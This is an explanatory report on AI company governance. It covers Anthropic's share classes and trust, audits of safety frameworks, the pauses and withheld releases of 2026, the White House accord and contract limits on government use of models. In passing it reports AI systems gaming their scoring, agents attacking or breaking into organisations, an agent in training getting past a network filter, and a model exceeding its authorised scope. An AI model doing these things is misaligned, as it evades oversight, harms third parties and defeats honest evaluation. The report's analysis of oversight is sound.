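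| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

Class F and Class T each consist of a single share. The trust uses Class T to choose and remove four of the seven directors. The founders use Class F to decide who fills the other three seats and the outcome of nearly every other shareholder vote. Public investors can therefore lose every vote they take part in, even if they all vote the same way.

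In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company presents the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in it. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though the founders helped to pick the first ones. One of the five seats was empty when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described the trust in October. The other trustees were:

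- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The list of trustees supports his view, though this may matter less than it seems. Someone who has run a central bank may be better at standing up to a chief executive than most alignment researchers. But the trustees would need other people to tell them whether a model was dangerous, and those people would probably work for Anthropic.

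The trust has appointed directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, but it doesn't seem to have removed any. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, another trust appointee, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried. The report doesn't mention any power to halt a release, but OpenAI's committee explicitly has that power.

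Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust controls its board. This exempts it from needing an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee. She is the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

### Who can override the trust

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a "failsafe" that protected shareholders from the trustees. The required majority would grow over time. The trustees could also agree to changes with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors.

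This failsafe drew criticism well before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. The company had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't check how large the majority had to be or who could form it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) reported that the agreement was still private in early October 2026. The company's charter had no route around the trustees, so loops concluded that any such route must be in the agreement.

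The listing has moved this power toward insiders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' Class E shares as carrying votes on specified protections, which fits that reading. An outside investor who wants faster releases can therefore no longer hope to remove the trust without the founders. But if the founders and employees want to release a model, the trust is weakest when it would be most needed.

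Each remaining founder gets one vote on how to use the founders' share, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that all seven currently have a vote. A founder keeps that vote even after giving away 98% of his or her shares. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A majority decides. That would return the decision to the investors the share is there to protect the company from, although the founders also own a lot of Class A stock.

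Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. Until then it keeps its full voting power, so if only three founders are left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes. Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will presumably elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board will also split into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, which slows a takeover. The trust's own share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

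### How a dispute over a release would play out

Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers conclude that a new model is too dangerous to release, and Dario Amodei disagrees with them.

1. Amodei would probably decide first. The 2024 version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework gave such decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", a job that went to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that requires managers to defer to the board on a release.
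2. The board could overrule him. If all four of the trust's directors wanted a stop, they would win by at least four votes to three. But one of their seats was empty in early October, and loops found that the chief executive could break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the seat is still empty and that rule outlived the listing, a three-three split would go Amodei's way.
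3. The trustees could change the board. They can't order a stop themselves, because Anthropic's filing rules out any authority over strategy or daily management. They can't dismiss Amodei either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They could remove a director who sided with him and appoint one who didn't. To do this they would have to hear about the dispute, agree among themselves and find a willing candidate, all before the launch.
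4. The founders and employees could respond by overruling the trust, if Mowshowitz is right about their powers.
5. A board that still wanted a stop could dismiss Amodei. It would then find out whether Anthropic's staff would follow him out, as OpenAI's staff had threatened to do for Altman.

The trustees do have a right to advance notice of some events. The examples loops gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the sale of most of the company's shares, but not a normal release. If the trustees first heard about a dispute after the launch, they could still push the board to withdraw the model, because it runs on computers Anthropic controls. Withdrawing it wouldn't undo an attack someone had already carried out with its help.

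If Amodei is the one who wants to hold the model back, the dispute ends quickly, because a shareholder who objects can't outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. Anthropic's structure therefore strongly supports a cautious chief executive but provides only a slow, indirect check on an incautious one.

### Who can enforce a public benefit duty

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit. Only shareholders can sue over a breach of that duty, not people harmed by the companies' models. The shareholders who sue must normally own at least 2% of the company between them, though in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

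Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit much cheaper. At the expected value of $1.5 trillion given in KSL, 2% of the company would cost $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares at the offering price. A wealthy person or small foundation worried about AI could now buy enough shares to sue, which would have been almost impossible before.

Winning a lawsuit against the directors would still be hard. The court would ask whether they had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some reasonable person could have approved. Even if they failed this test, they usually wouldn't have to pay damages personally. A board that read a serious report on a model's dangers, discussed it and then approved the release would probably be safe. The law also requires the company to tell shareholders at least every two years how it has pursued its public benefit,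 but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check this account.

Shareholders can also remove the duty. xAI dropped its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2024, and the change went largely unnoticed for more than a year. Delaware's default rule lets a board and an ordinary majority of shareholders do the same, though a company's charter can set a higher threshold. Anthropic has planned for the loss of the trust's share. Its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but those would be as hard to enforce as they are now.

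The duty is more useful as a defence. If a shareholder accuses directors of wasting the company's money by delaying a profitable model, the directors can answer that the law requires them to weigh other interests. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or give up opportunities for this reason, so people who bought shares in November can't easily claim that it misled them.

OpenAI's duty is stronger than Anthropic's in two respects. Its directors may not weigh profit against the mission on safety questions, and two attorneys general can enforce the conditions on the public's behalf. Anthropic has no charity above it, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to set conditions. An attorney general might still not sue a company worth more than a trillion dollars over a single release.

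### The case for founder control

Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is self-praise but has a serious argument behind it. Evidence from coal mines suggests that a stock market listing can make a company less safe. If investors can't remove the founders, Anthropic can skip a profitable release without risking a change of management. Power at Anthropic is also spread among seven people, while at SpaceX it rests mostly with Musk.

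Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies of this kind have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This suggests that investors will accept having few votes, so Anthropic may not have given up much money to get its structure, though it doesn't show that founder control caused the gains.

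However, the founders are also investors. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares in September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Each has promised to give away 80% of that, which would leave about $4 billion. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, a founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million after the gifts. The trustees have no such stake, which is a good reason to give them a say in whether to delay a model.

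A founder may hurry out of fear that a less careful rival will win, rather than for money. Taking votes away from investors does not address that fear.

Investors sometimes push for more safety. At Meta, shareholder activists spent years raising child safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about harm to children. Shareholders might have forced an earlier change, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg. Anthropic's investors would be similarly unable to force a change if they ever became more cautious than its founders.

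The most serious criticism is that none of these companies has given an independent outsider the power to force a stop. A government can still force one. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended all access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the US government's national security concerns, and it restored access on 1 July after the government lifted its ban. But officials have their own priorities, and their power doesn't help anyone worried about a model the government accepts. Anthropic's trustees come closest to an outside check built into a company, but they can act only by changing the board. Outside evaluators, even those with lasting access inside a company, can inspect a model and warn about it but can't stop it. Defenders of founder control could reply that an outsider with a veto might be wrong, or might use it to help a competitor. That concern is fair, but it is an argument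 for choosing the outsider carefully and limiting the veto to serious dangers.

### A test for the power to say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company claiming someone can stop a model should have to state four things. It would have to name the person who is responsible for the decision, not just a committee or a job title. It would also have to give the date the arrangement took effect and a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would then have to show that someone has used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that nobody has.

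On the public record in November 2026, the answers look roughly like this:

| Who might stop a release | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive | Sam Altman, or a designated alternative | April 2025, in its current framework | None | Managers have paused some work |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | None, though Zico Kolter chairs it | October 2025 | None | No known case |
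| Anthropic's board | None | Listed-company rules from November 2026 | None | No known case |
| Anthropic's trust | None, and it can act only through the board | Same | None | It has appointed directors, but no stop is known |

Google, Meta and xAI do well on the first requirement, because everyone knows who controls Meta and SpaceX. They have nothing like OpenAI's committee to meet the other requirements. The test therefore gives some credit to a company run by one powerful person. That seems right up to a point, because if Zuckerberg approves a dangerous model, it will be fairly easy to tell who was responsible.

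Apart from the suspension that the US government brought about in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 and announced the pauses as their own decisions. These pauses show that managers can stop work when they want to, but not that anyone can stop a manager who wants to continue, which is the harder case for both companies' structures.

The test may underrate powers that work by deterrence. A chief executive who knows that the committee would block a weak safety case may never submit one, leaving the committee with no stops to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly allow for this, since they don't treat the number of stops as a score and give more weight to decisions that changed after a challenge. A company could still count only the challenges it took seriously, so an outsider would have to check the records.

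Testing the procedure is a bigger problem. OpenAI's committee could halt a minor release for a day while observers watched, and publish how long the order took to reach the engineers. That would show whether the procedure works, but not whether the committee would use it when a rival was about to release a similar model and the delay might cost billions. A drill would still reveal simple failures, such as nobody knowing whom to call on a Sunday.

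Some of the missing information would be easy to provide. Without changing its share classes, Anthropic could publish the name of the person who decides on releases and state whether the board or the trust has ever stopped a release.

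## Do AI companies keep safety promises that become expensive?

Most of the largest AI companies have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and several once promised to stop work on any model they couldn't make safe. People often confuse three ways of judging such a promise: what the policy says, whether the company followed it, and whether following it made anything safer.

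Suppose a company promises that outsiders will test every new model before release. Anyone can read the policy and judge how clear it is, but checking whether outsiders tested the latest model is harder, because the company may hold the only records. Even if they tested it, they may have had only two days and missed a danger, or the company may have ignored their findings. A company with a vague policy might therefore be more careful in practice than one with an impressive policy.

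### Three audits

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had done so. Six others had promised a framework but not published one.

The audit comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. It has 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for example whether a framework states the most risk the company will accept. Two researchers gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two more checked the results. Anthropic came top with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every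 criterion would score 54%, so much of the gap isn't due to missing knowledge. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.)

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%.

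The broadest audit is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

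| Company | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | 2023 commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not a signatory | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead all three audits, which suggests that the audits measure a real difference between companies, but that difference could simply be how much each company publishes.

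The index has critics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of the graders share its worries. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral, a French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who let anyone download their models, since their customers can add whatever controls they need. That is a fair objection to judging safety only by a developer's paperwork, but a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so the promises it makes before release matter more.

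### What the scores leave out

The audits count promises but don't measure what each one costs. Still, Wang and colleagues found that results differed widely between promises. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only two, Google and Inflection, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Eleven scored zero for protecting their models' weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

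We would expect this result if companies kept the profitable promises and neglected the others. However, Wang and colleagues counted anything they couldn't find in public as a failure, and companies have good reason not to disclose their security measures. Some of the eleven companies also do very little model development of their own. The scores also can't show that a promise changed anything, because a company that was already testing its models in 2022 would get full credit for continuing.

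Scoring a company's safety framework gives credit for promises the company may not keep. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI's draft framework set specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cybersecurity tests in July 2025. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

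A company can also set a threshold so high that no dangerous model reaches it, and its framework would still earn marks for including a threshold. If investors or governments start to rely on these scores, rewriting the document will be the cheapest way for a company to improve its score.

Testing the models directly comes closer to measuring their safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to show how models behave when they carry out tasks on their own. One measure is how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole in the way its work is scored. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so least, in 0.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

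On that measure, a model from a company with a C did worse than one from a company with an F. Google's newest large models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text they were asked to process. The comparison is rough, since Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper line, but it suggests that a grade for a company's policies predicts little about any particular behaviour. The tracker isn't fully independent of the companies, because Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

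### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". By May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the 20%.

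The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total supply later grew tenfold, the team's share would have been 2% of the new total. OpenAI could have kept such a promise without much damage to its business, at least by the end of the four years. The difficulty was probably that the team needed chips in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI also wanted them to serve ChatGPT's users and train its next model.

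Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it was keeping the pledge, either. The company didn't say how it would count computing power or how much the team should have each year, and it never published what the team received. In early 2024, OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver the rest. That argument was much weaker once the team was gone, but no customer, investor or regulator had a contract they could use to enforce the pledge.

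### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a promise that would cost much more to keep. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing training if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

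Anthropic published its reasons for replacing the pledge. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that stopped will be less able to do safety research. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that a single company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements in its old policy. Anthropic now publishes its safety goals and regular reports on risk instead, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

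The index's reviewers called changes like this "moving goalposts" and recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge. They made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had weakened or dropped similar commitments. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that without clear limits the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

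A simpler objection to the new rule is that it excuses a company from pausing when a rival is close behind, which is when the company has the most reason to cut corners. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing. The old pledge was valuable because it applied even when a rival was close behind.

Whether one company's pause reduces the danger depends on how the danger arises. If each company that builds a powerful model adds its own chance of an accident, one company's pause makes everyone safer, even if the rest carry on. If the danger comes mainly from whoever builds such a model first, a pause by one company only changes who that is, and Anthropic's argument is much stronger. Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and hoped that others would follow, but it had already tried that for more than two years. Other companies published frameworks in that time, but their promises to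 pause mostly used phrases such as "may consider", and Stelling and colleagues found that top executives usually kept the final decision.

The previous version of the policy also had an exception. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind's framework now similarly lets it take competitors' models into account. If every company's standard depends on what the others do, one company that relaxes its safeguards gives the rest a reason to relax theirs.

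Anthropic at least changed its promise openly. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Google DeepMind and xAI, which weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. Anthropic also changed the pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice, so it never broke its word the way OpenAI seems to have. That is more honest, but the public is no better protected if a company can always withdraw a promise just before it becomes expensive.

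Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in the same month as the rewrite, so the rewrite doesn't show that the company avoids every large sacrifice for safety. But Anthropic does appear to have ruled out slowing down on its own. Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus as saying that it won't slow AI development unless the whole industry does. He also thinks the company is understating to investors how much it would really give up for safety.

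### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up something for safety in 2026. These were the main cases:

| Decision | Trigger | Length | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Two months until newer models arrived | Sales of other models |
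| August: OpenAI pauses training that prepares its latest models for release | An attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face in July | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Existing products |
| August: Anthropic stops outside cybersecurity tests and pauses its riskier training environments | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Less risky training, and new releases |
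| September: OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter | Not stated, but it released new models by 19 November | Less capable models |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Permanent for that version | Existing products |

Neither company has said how much revenue it lost. Anthropic offered the organisations using Mythos Preview up to $100 million in free usage, but this was partly an investment, since many of them were potential customers. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved, in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the models available by 19 November. OpenAI therefore went without a newer model for at most seven weeks, and it still had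 GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release on 3 September.

A company's reason for stopping helps show whether it keeps its promises. A company that stops because its own rule requires it will probably stop again in the same situation. One that stops after an accident has shown only that it reacts to accidents, and one that stops because a government asked may not stop under a different government.

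None of the five cases is a clear example of a company following its own rule, but OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra in August comes close. OpenAI's frontier safety framework says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has worked out suitable safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. But the longer training pause came after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI then said it would revise its safety rules, apparently because it had decided the existing ones weren't enough.

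OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also looks like a safety framework working as intended, because a test found a problem and OpenAI did not release the model. But reports of the decision came three days after news of the company's broader pause, and a US senator had already opened an inquiry into the company. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the same test result would have stopped the release when the company was under less scrutiny.

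OpenAI's other pause and Anthropic's pause of training both followed incidents. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any known harm, but wrote in its report on the model that the Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the restriction. It is encouraging that the company accepted this cost voluntarily, but it could also have released the model without breaking a promise.

Governments requested some of the other restrictions that year. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, then opened it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led to the suspension in June.

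OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work more than once when they thought it was dangerous, so their defenders can fairly argue that a binding pledge isn't needed. But each pause was fairly short, and customers could keep using existing models. Both companies also paused some training in August, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. The pledge that Anthropic dropped could have required it to stop until safeguards were ready, even as rivals overtook it. No company has yet faced that situation, so a few weeks of lost training are weak evidence of how one would behave.

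### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* both describe four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they might break into computer systems.
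2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but it isn't legally binding. It sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, and doesn't name the auditors or explain what they must test. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the government's displeasure. Displeasing the government could be serious for a company that wants government contracts or export permits, but that depends on whether officials care more about this promise than about fast progress.

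The administration has given mixed signals about whether it will regulate AI companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August it met the leading companies about rules for frontier models that it was keeping private. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If the companies believe that, they have a reason to comply now in the hope of avoiding a stricter law.

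US officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and announced a timetable, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. Each is to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

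These deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September, since the test is now whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. They are less useful for judging whether the auditor will be any good. Each company apparently chooses its own, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The promise also requires little change at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety committees. It requires more at Meta and xAI, where a truly independent committee would have to stand up to Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk.

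The 2023 commitments suggest that companies may fall short of their promises if nobody checks. Wang and colleagues blamed vague wording and a lack of monitoring, and recommended that future promises be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by bringing in outside auditors, and the new dates are precise. But it gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same four duties as OpenAI, and none of them requires companies to publish the auditor's findings.

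California's SB 53 goes further than the accord by making some promises enforceable. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its framework. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine for one breach equals about eight minutes of revenue. The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. And because the fine applies only to promises in the framework, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

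Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did about each part of it. For the accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. A useful report would name the auditor, list the models it examined, and describe any release or training run the company delayed because of the audit's findings.

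## What can a supply contract control about the use of an AI model?

Usually nobody can sue an AI company for breaking a public safety pledge, but a supply contract gives the other party the right to sue if the company breaks its terms. A contract can also restrict what customers do with a model, whereas a frontier safety framework mostly covers what the developer does. Whether the restriction works depends on its wording, who may interpret it, and how much of the customer's use the supplier can see.

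### What the contract settles

Contracts for general-purpose models normally give the customer a broad right to use the model, subject to the supplier's usage policy. If the contract adopts the policy "as amended from time to time", the supplier can ban more uses without the customer's consent, but if it adopts the version in force at signing, the customer has to agree to any change.

A contract can also override a usage policy without changing the policy's text, because contracts usually state which document prevails when two conflict. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, proposed a clause for AI contracts. The clause would have overridden suppliers' own licence terms, even ones the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

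The two sides may also disagree about what a term means. In an ordinary commercial contract, each acts on its own reading and a court settles the matter later, so whoever can act first has the advantage. US government contracts favour the customer. Tillipman (2026) explains in the Lawfare essay *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a supplier in a dispute with an agency typically has to keep working and claim money afterwards. The Pentagon can also buy AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard purchasing rules and give a supplier only the protections it negotiates. Anthropic's agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was one of these.

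The remedy matters because a court may take months or years to rule. Suppose a customer starts a banned use that will last 100 days, and the supplier notices on day 10. If the supplier can suspend access at once, it prevents 90 days of the use. If it must first give the customer 30 days to stop, it prevents 60. If it can only claim damages, it prevents none, even if it wins. Termination is more drastic than suspension because the supplier loses the customer, and a customer that depends on the model may fight to keep access.

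Government contracts often let an agency inspect its supplier's records, but a supplier would need to inspect the agency's records to check whether it is obeying a limit on use, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to allow. Suppliers and customers also disagree about the timing of updates. Customers want warning before a new version changes how their software behaves, but a supplier that finds a flaw in its filter wants to fix it the same day.

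Many customers get a model as part of another company's product. The developer then has no contract with the user, and its limits on use reach the user only if each company in the chain passes them on. Government terms have to be passed in the opposite direction, from the customer back to the developer. *GSA's New AI Clause*, from Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every requirement, although it gets the model on standard online terms that it can't negotiate.

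### One ban, worded three ways

An agency might buy phone-location records covering 20 million Americans from data brokers and use a model to work out where each person lives, where they worship and whom they meet. Lawyers disagree about whether this requires a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think it needed one for location data it had bought, so an agency's lawyer might approve the programme in good faith.

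What the supplier can do about it depends heavily on how the contract deals with surveillance:

| | Ban stated in the contract | Reference to existing law | Any-lawful-use clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible wording | No bulk profiling of people in the US, whatever the source of the data | Domestic surveillance only as the Constitution and surveillance laws allow | Any lawful purpose |
| Does the programme break it? | Yes | Only if it is illegal | Only if it is illegal |
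| Who might notice? | The supplier, if it can see the requests, or else an inspector or whistleblower | The same people, but they would also need to know the law | The same, though the supplier has less reason to look |
| Who decides first? | The supplier, if it can suspend access | The agency's lawyers | The agency's lawyers |
| Likely remedy | Suspension or termination, if the contract allows them | A claim after the event | A claim after the event, if a court finds the use illegal |

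A contract clause that refers to existing law gives the supplier little more control than one that allows any lawful use, because both permit whatever the law permits. The reference can help if the contract fixes the law as it stood on the day of signing, because the permitted uses wouldn't widen if the law were later relaxed. OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement does this, but Tillipman points out that outsiders can't judge how well it works without the full text.

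A contract can ban mass surveillance that the law allows, but it has to define the term. Profiling 20 million people is obviously mass surveillance, but tracking 500 people at one protest might not be. OpenAI's agreement uses the word "intentionally", and Tillipman warns that a ban on intentional surveillance may not cover information about Americans that an agency comes across while pursuing another task. A workable ban would probably have to set a threshold for the number of people affected, cover data the agency buys, and state what the agency must do with information it gathers by accident.

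The Pentagon says that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that it has no interest in doing it, according to an official's statement in Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. A stronger argument for the government is that if a supplier can suspend access, that decision belongs to a private company whose managers voters can't remove. The company can judge from partial information that an agency has crossed a line, and then cut off a tool that soldiers are relying on in the middle of an operation. But under the other two wordings, the agency judges its own conduct, often in secret, and a court may never hear about it.

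### What the supplier can see and change

A supplier can enforce a ban on a use only with safeguards that work where the model runs. Refusals trained into the model are part of its files, so they work anywhere, though a customer who holds those files may be able to train the refusals away. A filter is separate software, so it works only if whoever runs the computers also runs the filter.

The typical position is roughly this:

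| Where the model runs | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can change |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cloud | Requests and answers, unless the contract limits what it may keep | It can update the filter or suspend the customer within minutes |
| A partner's platform | Whatever the partner passes on | It can ask the partner to act, or withdraw the model from the partner |
| A customer's classified network | Nothing, unless its staff have security clearance and access | Only what the customer agrees to install |

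Some deployments combine the last two rows. For example, Claude runs on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Tillipman notes that a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the company that integrates the model may govern the model's use in such cases. The developer may then have no direct claim against the agency.

Even a supplier that sees every request might miss the surveillance programme. A request to summarise one person's movements looks like ordinary detective work. If the agency processes its 20 million people over 30 nights, it sends about 670,000 requests a night, which the supplier could easily notice in the account's records. But the supplier couldn't tell the purpose from the volume alone, because a phone company studying traffic might send a similar number. The records also may not show which people are Americans.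 The supplier would probably have to ask the customer what it was doing.

Tillipman thinks technical controls may prevent a use of the model when someone attempts it, while contract terms only let the parties argue about it later. However, a supplier can run a filter on someone else's network only if the contract allows it, so technical controls also depend on what the parties negotiate.

### American purchasing rules in late 2026

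On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. Defense One (2026) reported that it required standard "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The strategy also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this can reasonably be read as covering filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms. If so, a supplier that accepts an any-lawful-use clause but keeps a filter that blocks some lawful uses hasn't given the Pentagon what it wants.

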